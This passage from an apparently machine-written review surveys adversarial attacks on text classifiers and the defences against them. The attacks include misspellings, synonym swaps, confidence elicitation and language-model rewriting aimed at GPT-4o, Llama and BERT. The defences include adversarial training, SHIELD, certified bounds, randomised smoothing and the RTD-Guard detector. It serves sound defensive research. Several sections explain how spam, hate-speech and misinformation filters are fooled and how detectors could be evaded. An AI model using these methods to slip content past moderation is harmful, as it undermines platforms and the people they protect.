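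Invisible characters did more damage. When one was inserted after every character, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 57.5 percent of the problems, down from 95.6 percent. With three, it solved 2.2 percent, while DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6 percent. These results show that strong models can read badly damaged text, but an attack on a sentiment classifier only needs the model to misread one or two decisive words.

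*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* compared character edits with word substitutions on four misinformation tasks. The table averages the results for an LSTM, BERT and two fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. It shows how often the attacks changed the label and the average number of queries per text.

| Task | DeepWordBug (characters) | Queries | BERT-Attack (words) | Queries |
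|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided news articles | 33% | 391 | 90% | 910 |
| Propaganda sentences | 26% | 27 | 72% | 76 |
| Fact-checking | 31% | 54 | 83% | 153 |
| Rumours on Twitter | 19% | 236 | 62% | 860 |

Word substitution changed the label about three times as often but used two to four times as many queries. A character attack that tested several misspellings of each word, as TextBugger does, would probably do better than DeepWordBug.

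*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) also found that a larger model was not reliably safer. It scores an attack by multiplying three numbers, which measure whether the label changed and how close the altered text is to the original in meaning and in characters. When the aim was to pass off unreliable text as credible, the best attack scored higher on the larger Gemma than on BERT in three of four tasks, for example 0.52 against 0.41 on fact-checking. When any change of label counted as a success, Gemma was clearly harder to attack than BERT on two tasks, slightly easier on one and about the same on the other.

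### Asking the model how sure it is

An attacker who controls the prompt but cannot see token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence in words. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, ask the model for several guesses at the label (20 for film reviews and news), then for its confidence in each guess, from "highest" (five points) to "lowest" (one point). A label's score is its share of all the points, leaving out some constants that the method adds.

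Suppose a model makes three guesses about "Slow plot but truly wonderful acting": positive with high confidence (4), positive with medium (3) and negative with low (2). The positive score is 7/9, or 0.78. The attacker then replaces "wonderful" with "wondrous", and the guesses become positive with medium confidence (3), positive with low (2) and negative with medium (3). The positive score drops to 5/8, or 0.63, so the attacker keeps the new word.

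The rest of the attack is ordinary word substitution that changes at most five words and keeps sentence similarity at 0.84 or higher. In one review, it changed "refreshingly serious look" to "blithely serious heed", which turned Llama-3-8B's label from positive to negative. The table compares the attack's success rates with those of SSPAttack, which uses only labels.

| Target | Dataset | SSPAttack | With elicited confidence |
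|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Film reviews (SST-2) | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | AG News | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Film reviews (SST-2) | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B | AG News | 20.0% | 38.3% |

Successful attacks on Llama-3-8B took 26 queries on film reviews and 42 on news, compared with 83 and 153 for SSPAttack. But each query uses more tokens, because getting the model's confidence takes two prompts and a long answer. The method also doesn't help someone who can only post comments on a website, because the site instructs the model to return only a label.

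### Texts made on small local models

An attacker can also prepare texts on models much smaller than the target. Liu and colleagues tested how well SEP-Attack transfers from small local classifiers to three prompted language models. The BERT rows repeat the earlier results for comparison, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Dataset | Target | Accuracy before | Attack success | Accuracy after |
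|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT (fine-tuned) | 93.0% | 58.8% | 38% |
| AG News | Llama-3-8B | 81.6% | 38.7% | 50% |
| AG News | Mistral-7B | 75.0% | 41.6% | 44% |
| AG News | GPT-3.5 | 82.4% | 32.3% | 56% |
| Yelp | BERT (fine-tuned) | 97.1% | 93.0% | 7% |
| Yelp | Llama-3-8B | 94.2% | 65.0% | 33% |
| Yelp | Mistral-7B | 93.6% | 72.9% | 25% |
| Yelp | GPT-3.5 | 95.0% | 64.4% | 34% |

The prompted models were less accurate than BERT before the attack but more robust to it. This does not prove that prompting is safer than fine-tuning, because the local models included two close relatives of BERT and so were more similar to BERT than to the other targets.

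Random variation may also account for some of the successes. Many language models choose each token partly at random, so the same text can get different labels on different runs. If a model gave an unaltered text a different label 5 percent of the time, at least one of SEP-Attack's ten tries would succeed by chance about 40 percent of the time. Real classifiers are probably unstable mainly on borderline texts, and setting the randomness to zero removes most of the problem. Sending each unaltered text ten times would measure the effect, but the published results do not include this control.

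All three language models are old. GPT-3.5 is from the generation of models used in the first ChatGPT in 2022, and Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B came out in 2023 and 2024, respectively.

### Tests on newer models

Wang and colleagues ran several label-only attacks on GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025), alongside their own copying attack. The most successful older method, word substitution guided by elicited confidence, changed the label of 58 to 60 percent of emotional tweets and 56 to 67 percent of film reviews, with 12 to 17 queries per text. HQA-Attack and LeapAttack succeeded on 29 to 36 percent of texts. The GPT-4.1 figures for these two attacks match each other on both datasets, even in the number of queries, so someone probably copied one set by mistake.

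These rates are much higher than those Formento and colleagues found on smaller models, perhaps because the classifiers chose among five or six labels, some of them close in meaning, and any change of label counted as a success.

*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models recognise what kind of request a text makes. It uses maths problems disguised at three levels: changed words, changed structure and changed genre. GPT-5 (2025) classified 98, 98 and 64 percent correctly at the three levels, and the smaller GPT-5-Nano 93, 64 and 34 percent. The texts were fixed, so an attacker who adapted each one to the model's answers might cause more errors. The study also used Qwen3 to compare small networks trained on the model's internal values with methods that need no training. The trained networks lost accuracy sharply at the first two levels,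 while the training-free methods kept some of theirs. Both failed almost completely at the third level.

None of these studies attacked a leading general-purpose model of late 2026. The closest is Lan and colleagues' test of Jev, a specialised decision model. Liu and colleagues' 2026 results on commercial services from Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud don't show how vulnerable leading general-purpose models are either, because Liu and colleagues do not identify the models behind those services.

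### Language models as writers of adversarial text

Word substitution keeps the original sentence structure, whereas a language model can rewrite whole phrases. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, present an attack called TREPAT that works as follows:

1. It splits the text into sentences or shorter fragments.
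2. A language model rephrases each fragment, for example in a more informal style.
3. A program compares each new version with the original and breaks it into separate changes. If "rise of food prices is resulting in" becomes "surge in food prices has caused", the changes are "rise of" to "surge in" and "is resulting in" to "has caused".
4. A beam search combines the changes, using the target's scores, until the label changes.

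A simpler version skips the last two steps and submits the whole rephrased fragments. The table shows how often each method changed BERT's label with at most 50 queries per text. The word-substitution column gives the best of three methods.

| Task | Average words | Word substitution | TREPAT, separate changes | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences | 24 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
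| Fact-checking | 41 | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours on Twitter | 320 | 6.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| One-sided news articles | 709 | 11.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

TREPAT's advantage depends on a small query budget. With 250 queries, a beam search over single words scored higher than TREPAT on the study's combined measure of success and similarity. The size of the writing model hardly mattered, and one with a billion parameters gave the best results on two of the four tasks.

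Whole rephrasings fooled BERT most often but could stray from the original. On propaganda sentences, their automatic similarity score was 0.54, compared with 0.71 for separate changes. Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those from word substitution without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's version as closer in meaning 64 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the task. They were less impressed by its style, and on fact-checking they found the word-substitution texts more natural 60 percent of the time. These are relative judgements, so the preferred text may still have changed the meaning.

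A language model can also plan the attack. Dynamic Deceptor, a method from *From Insight to Exploit*, uses four successive prompts to have a language model explain why the target assigned its label, turn the explanation into instructions, rewrite the text and score how similar the result is to the original. The cycle repeats up to eight times. Static Deceptor skips the first two prompts. The table shows success rates against GPT-4o for both methods and for PromptAttack, an earlier method that gives a language model fixed instructions to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase.

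| Task | PromptAttack | Static Deceptor | Dynamic Deceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 1.0% | 25.3% | 51.5% |
| Hate speech | 0.0% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Toxic comments | 0.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| False political statements | 1.2% | 63.1% | 65.5% |

A language model wrote the texts in all three columns, so feedback from the target seems to explain the difference. The average cost per text was $0.015 for the static version and $0.070 for the dynamic one. On spam messages, this works out at about $0.06 and $0.14 per success.

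The texts that Dynamic Deceptor used to fool GPT-4o also fooled other classifiers 68 to 100 percent of the time, far more often than most transferred texts in earlier studies. One likely reason is that some of them no longer deserved their original label. The researchers read the rewritten comments and found many less aggressive than the originals. Przybyła and colleagues also saw language models replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms. The rewritten spam often had placeholders instead of links and phone numbers. A spammer would have to put the real ones back, which might make the message recognisable as spam again.

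## Making classifiers harder to fool

Spelling correction and character cleaning don't stop synonym attacks, so an operator has to change the classifier or check texts for signs of tampering.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data with their correct labels, so that the classifier learns to ignore the alterations. TextBugger retrained each of its local models with 2,000 adversarial texts. Its attack had fooled the original models on 80 to 95 percent of texts, but the retrained models misclassified only 11.0 to 28.0 percent of the adversarial texts. Accuracy on unaltered texts changed by −4.1 to +2.6 percentage points.

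"Is BERT Really Robust?", the paper that introduced TextFooler, found a much smaller benefit. Retraining BERT from scratch, with texts that had fooled it added to the training data, raised its accuracy under attack only from 11.5 to 18.7 percent on MR, the short film reviews, and from 4.0 to 8.3 percent on SNLI. The attack did have to change more words, 21.0 percent on MR instead of 16.7.

The main difference is that the TextBugger test replayed old adversarial texts, while the TextFooler test ran a new attack on the retrained model. Suppose a classifier is retrained to label "Slow plot but genuinely wondrous acting" as positive. It will then pass a replay test that uses the same sentence. But an attacker who returns to the original review and queries the retrained classifier may find that "remarkable" now fools it. Replaying old texts therefore measures protection against attackers who reuse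 them, but provides little evidence of protection against attackers who can search again.

The two tests also used different attacks and classifiers, so this may not explain the whole gap. TextBugger's retraining table lists 10,662 unaltered texts for MR, which is the entire dataset, so the retrained models may have learned from the originals of the texts used to test them. This is another reason the TextBugger results may be too favourable.

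Training on more altered examples helps only up to a point, because they cover a tiny part of what an attacker can try. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, calculated that the median IMDB review has 10^31 versions under their substitution rules. Adding four randomly altered copies of each training review raised a CNN's accuracy under a new genetic attack from 7.9 to 35.2 percent. Even with up to 64 copies per review, the CNN did not become highly robust.

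Training on one kind of edit may also give little protection against another, as Salman and colleagues found with lookalike characters in spam.

### Adversarial training in Bangla

In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training on Bangla sentiment classifiers. They trained five language models on four datasets, adding paraphrases, texts translated into English and back, or adversarial texts from all their attack families. The table shows how often new attacks still succeeded, averaged over models and datasets.

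| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all families |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |

Using all the families worked best, but only by a few points, and BAE still fooled the models on more than half of the texts. The experiment has no matching results for models without this training, so it cannot show how much the training helped.

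The nearest comparison is a separate test of an undefended classifier built on BanglaBERT, a model pretrained on Bangla. Paraphrases fooled it on about 13 percent of texts and back-translations on 14 to 18 percent. The adversarially trained BanglaBERT models were fooled no less often, at 16 and 23 percent, but they were tested on different texts.

The choice of model made a larger difference. BAE succeeded on 40.2 percent of texts against MuRIL, which covers many Indian languages, and on 64.2 percent against BanglishBERT, a model made for Bangla. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that MuRIL's broader subword vocabulary protects it, but they did not test this. They used one random seed, and nobody checked whether the altered texts kept their meaning.

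### Randomly weighted experts

Most attacks with score access compare the classifier's confidence before and after each edit, which works only if the classifier stays the same between queries. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, remove that assumption. They replace the classifier's last layer with five small networks, called heads, and train them to rely on different features of the text. If head j gives the label scores s_j, the output is

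output = (1/5) · sum over heads j of α_j · w_j · s_j

The weight w_j depends on the text, and α_j is partly random. When an attacker changes a word, the classifier's confidence may change because of the word or because the weights have shifted, so the attacker can choose a poor edit.

The new layer adds about 8 percent to BERT's parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. On average, BERT and RoBERTa performed the same on unaltered texts as before. The next table gives average accuracy under new attacks by TextFooler, DeepWordBug and PWWS on film reviews, hate speech and clickbait headlines.

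| Defence | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Adversarial training | 45% | 44% |
| SHIELD | 58% | 62% |

SHIELD's gains varied widely between tasks. Averaged over the study's 14 attacks, it raised BERT's accuracy from 65 to 88 percent on clickbait but only from 27 to 36 percent on film reviews.

These figures probably overstate SHIELD's performance somewhat. Le and colleagues tuned the amount of randomness against TextFooler and DeepWordBug, two of the three attacks in the table, and reported only their best model.

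### SEP-Attack against defended classifiers

SHIELD's random weights interfere with a search, but an attacker who prepares a text on local models finishes searching before the text reaches the target. Le and colleagues say they designed SHIELD mainly against direct attacks, not transfer attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested SEP-Attack, their ensemble attack, against BERT with SHIELD and against BERT after adversarial training with HotFlip, a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose character and word changes. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

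| Dataset | Defence | Accuracy before | Attack success | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | None | 93.0% | 58.8% | 38% |
| AG News | HotFlip training | 91.6% | 33.3% | 61% |
| AG News | SHIELD | 88.0% | 47.1% | 47% |
| IMDB | None | 90.9% | 99.1% | 1% |
| IMDB | HotFlip training | 89.6% | 85.4% | 13% |
| IMDB | SHIELD | 88.0% | 97.9% | 2% |

HotFlip training gave useful protection on short news stories but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.4 points. On long film reviews, neither defence came close to stopping the attack. SEP-Attack had ten tries per text and could change about 32 words in an average IMDB review. Some successful attacks may also have changed the text's meaning, and no defence should be expected to keep the original label in those cases.

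SHIELD's results against direct attacks were mixed too. With 100 queries per text, TextBugger's success rate on IMDB fell from 13.6 to 4.5 percent, but HQA-Attack's success rate on AG News rose from 33.0 to 41.6 percent.

### Bounding every permitted substitution

A certified classifier comes with a proof that no permitted alteration to a particular text will change its correct label. The proof holds regardless of how the attacker searches. The method can cover an enormous number of altered versions without checking each one separately.

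Take an invented classifier that adds up one score per word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero.

| Word | Score | Lowest score among its permitted synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | −0.8 | −1.1 (Sluggish) |
| plot | 0.0 | −0.1 (storyline) |
| but | 0.1 | 0.1 (no synonyms) |
| truly | 0.5 | 0.3 (genuinely) |
| wonderful | 2.0 | 1.2 (wondrous) |
| acting | 0.2 | 0.1 (performing) |
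| Total | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Each of the five replaceable words can be kept or swapped for one of eight synonyms, so the review has 59,049 versions. The lowest score among them is 0.5, so the classifier labels them all positive.

A neural network needs the same calculation at every layer, a technique called interval bound propagation. Jia and colleagues first find the lowest value l_j and the highest value u_j that entry j of a word's vector can take across the permitted words. If the next layer computes a weighted sum with weights a_j and a constant b, its highest possible output is

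b + sum over j of [max(a_j, 0) · u_j + min(a_j, 0) · l_j]

Swapping u_j and l_j gives the lowest value. The highest and lowest values become the range for the next layer, and this repeats up to the final output. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case, the text is certified.

The ranges include combinations of values that no real word has, so they are wider than necessary, and a text that fails the test may still be safe. To keep the ranges narrow, Jia and colleagues trained their models to minimise a mixture of the ordinary error and the worst-case bound.

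The best model on IMDB, a CNN, was certified correct on 74.2 percent of reviews. A genetic attack left it with 75.0 percent accuracy, so the certified lower bound was very tight. Training the model this way lowered its ordinary accuracy from 89 to 81 percent. Training took two to four times as long as usual across the models, but certifying 1,000 reviews took only five seconds.

The simpler approach of giving all synonyms the same vector fails because chains of near-synonyms connect words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues grouped their 50,000-word vocabulary this way, one group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

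### Voting over altered copies

Interval bounds require access to every layer of the classifier, and they work on whole-word vectors, so they cannot be used with most subword models. Randomised smoothing requires only the labels the classifier returns. The operator makes many randomly altered copies of each incoming text, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small edit by an attacker changes the mix of copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a clear majority.

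Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, make the copies by replacing each word with a random choice from a list of related words. The lists for two synonyms overlap heavily, so "wonderful" and "wondrous" produce mostly the same copies. If o_i is the smallest overlap between word i's list and the list of any of its synonyms, an attacker who may replace every word can shift a label's share of the vote by at most

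q = 1 − o_1 · o_2 · … · o_n

The correct label is certain to win if its lead over the runner-up exceeds 2q. With five replaceable words and overlaps of 0.98, q is about 0.10, so a vote of 80 to 20 percent is safe. With 215 such words, q would be 0.99 and no majority would be enough. The lists for long reviews therefore need to overlap almost completely.

Longer lists overlap more but make the copies less faithful to the original. With a CNN on IMDB, lists of up to 20 words gave 88.5 percent ordinary accuracy, with 65.6 percent of reviews certified. Lists of up to 100 gave 88.1 percent accuracy with 81.2 percent certified, and lists of up to 1,000 gave 67.5 percent accuracy with 65.1 percent certified.

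With BERT, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35 percent of IMDB reviews. TextFooler cut ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91 percent to 20.1 percent. The guarantee covers only replacements in the defender's own synonym table, not inserted words or synonyms from other sources. It is also statistical, because the operator estimates the vote from a sample.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) covers any insertion, deletion or substitution of whole words. The method makes copies of a text by deleting most of its words at random. If it deletes each word with probability p, an edit to r words can affect only the copies that keep at least one of those words, which make up a share of 1 − p^r.

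Suppose p is 0.9 and the vote is 95 to 5 percent. Five edits can affect at most 41 percent of the copies, so the worst possible result is 54 to 46, and the label stays the same. Six edits could change the label, so the certified radius is five words.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, undefended | With CERT-ED | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 words |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words |
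| Spam emails | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 words |
| Satirical news | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 words |

The method suits spam and unreliable news, where many words point to the same label. It does worse on film reviews, where a few words can decide the sentiment. Attackers also usually change far more than two words; TextFooler altered about 13 in an average IMDB review.

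Voting takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues classified 1,000 copies for each prediction and another 4,000 to estimate the radius. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models, where the extra computation matters more. At the illustrative price used earlier, classifying 1,000 copies of a 300-token review would cost 46 cents, compared with less than a tenth of a cent for one classification.

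### Detecting replaced words

A detector leaves the classifier as it is and flags suspicious texts for rejection or human review. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use a part of the language model ELECTRA that learned, during its original training, to spot words that another model had swapped in. It needs no adversarial examples and no access to the classifier's internals:

1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
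2. The detector hides the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It sends both the original and the masked text to the classifier.
4. It raises an alarm if the confidence in the original prediction changes by more than about 0.3.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier labelled a technology story as world news with a confidence of 0.54. After masking, it labelled the story as technology again, with a confidence of 0.96.

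The table shows the share of adversarial texts detected when the threshold allows false alarms on 10 percent of unaltered texts. All the attacks targeted BERT.

| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |
| IMDB | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Yelp | 99.1% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 100% |

WDR, a competing detector that deletes each word in turn, came close to RTD-Guard on most of these tests but took 384 seconds to process 2,444 news stories. RTD-Guard took 35 seconds, and the classifier alone took nine.

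The false alarms would be a serious problem on a busy website. If 100 of every 100,000 comments are adversarial, the detector catches about 98 of them but also flags 9,990 ordinary comments, so only about 1 in 100 flagged comments is an attack. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the published table does not show how many attacks it would miss.

Zhu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. ELECTRA is public, so such an attacker could run it locally and discard any substitute that it flags. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) argues for testing defences against attackers who know how the defences work, following the principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

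An attacker can also target the detector. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes altered texts that the detector flags as attacks even though the classifier still labels them correctly, so that moderators stop trusting the detector. Detection accuracy fell by an average of 39 points for WDR, 61 for FGWS, which is based on word frequency, and 36 for UAPAD. Taking the classifier's confidence into account restored accuracy to as much as 80 percent. The tests did not include RTD-Guard.

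Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard only against word-level attacks and only in English. The detector also needs a version of ELECTRA trained on the right language, which may be feasible for Bangla because BanglaBERT has an ELECTRA-style design.

### Defending against transferred texts

An operator worried about transfer attacks needs defences that work on a single finished text. If the attacker built the local models from public data, there are no probing queries for monitoring to detect, and hiding the classifier's scores does not hinder the attack. SHIELD is a poor choice for the same reason, as its results against SEP-Attack confirm.

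Certified methods fit this threat best in principle, because their guarantee is the same whether the attacker searched for adversarial text on the target or on another model. CERT-ED also outperformed RanMASK, an earlier smoothing method, in 18 of 25 tests with transferred attacks. CERT-ED is a reasonable option for detecting spam or unreliable news, where it lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one point, if the operator has enough computing power. For long reviews, its certified radius is too small to rule out an attack like SEP-Attack.

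Adversarial training takes less computation to run because it adds none after training. The HotFlip results support using it for short texts. An operator could also train on adversarial texts made with several local models, then test the classifier on new ones made with models left out of training. This test would be closer to a real attack than reusing texts made against an earlier version of the classifier.

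Detection is harder to judge because the RTD-Guard tests used texts tuned directly on the target. Many of TextFooler's texts barely fool the target, so masking five tokens can easily reverse its prediction. SEP-Attack is designed to avoid such borderline texts. If it alters 32 words in a review, at least 27 of them remain after the detector masks five, so the target's confidence may not change enough for the detector to flag the text.
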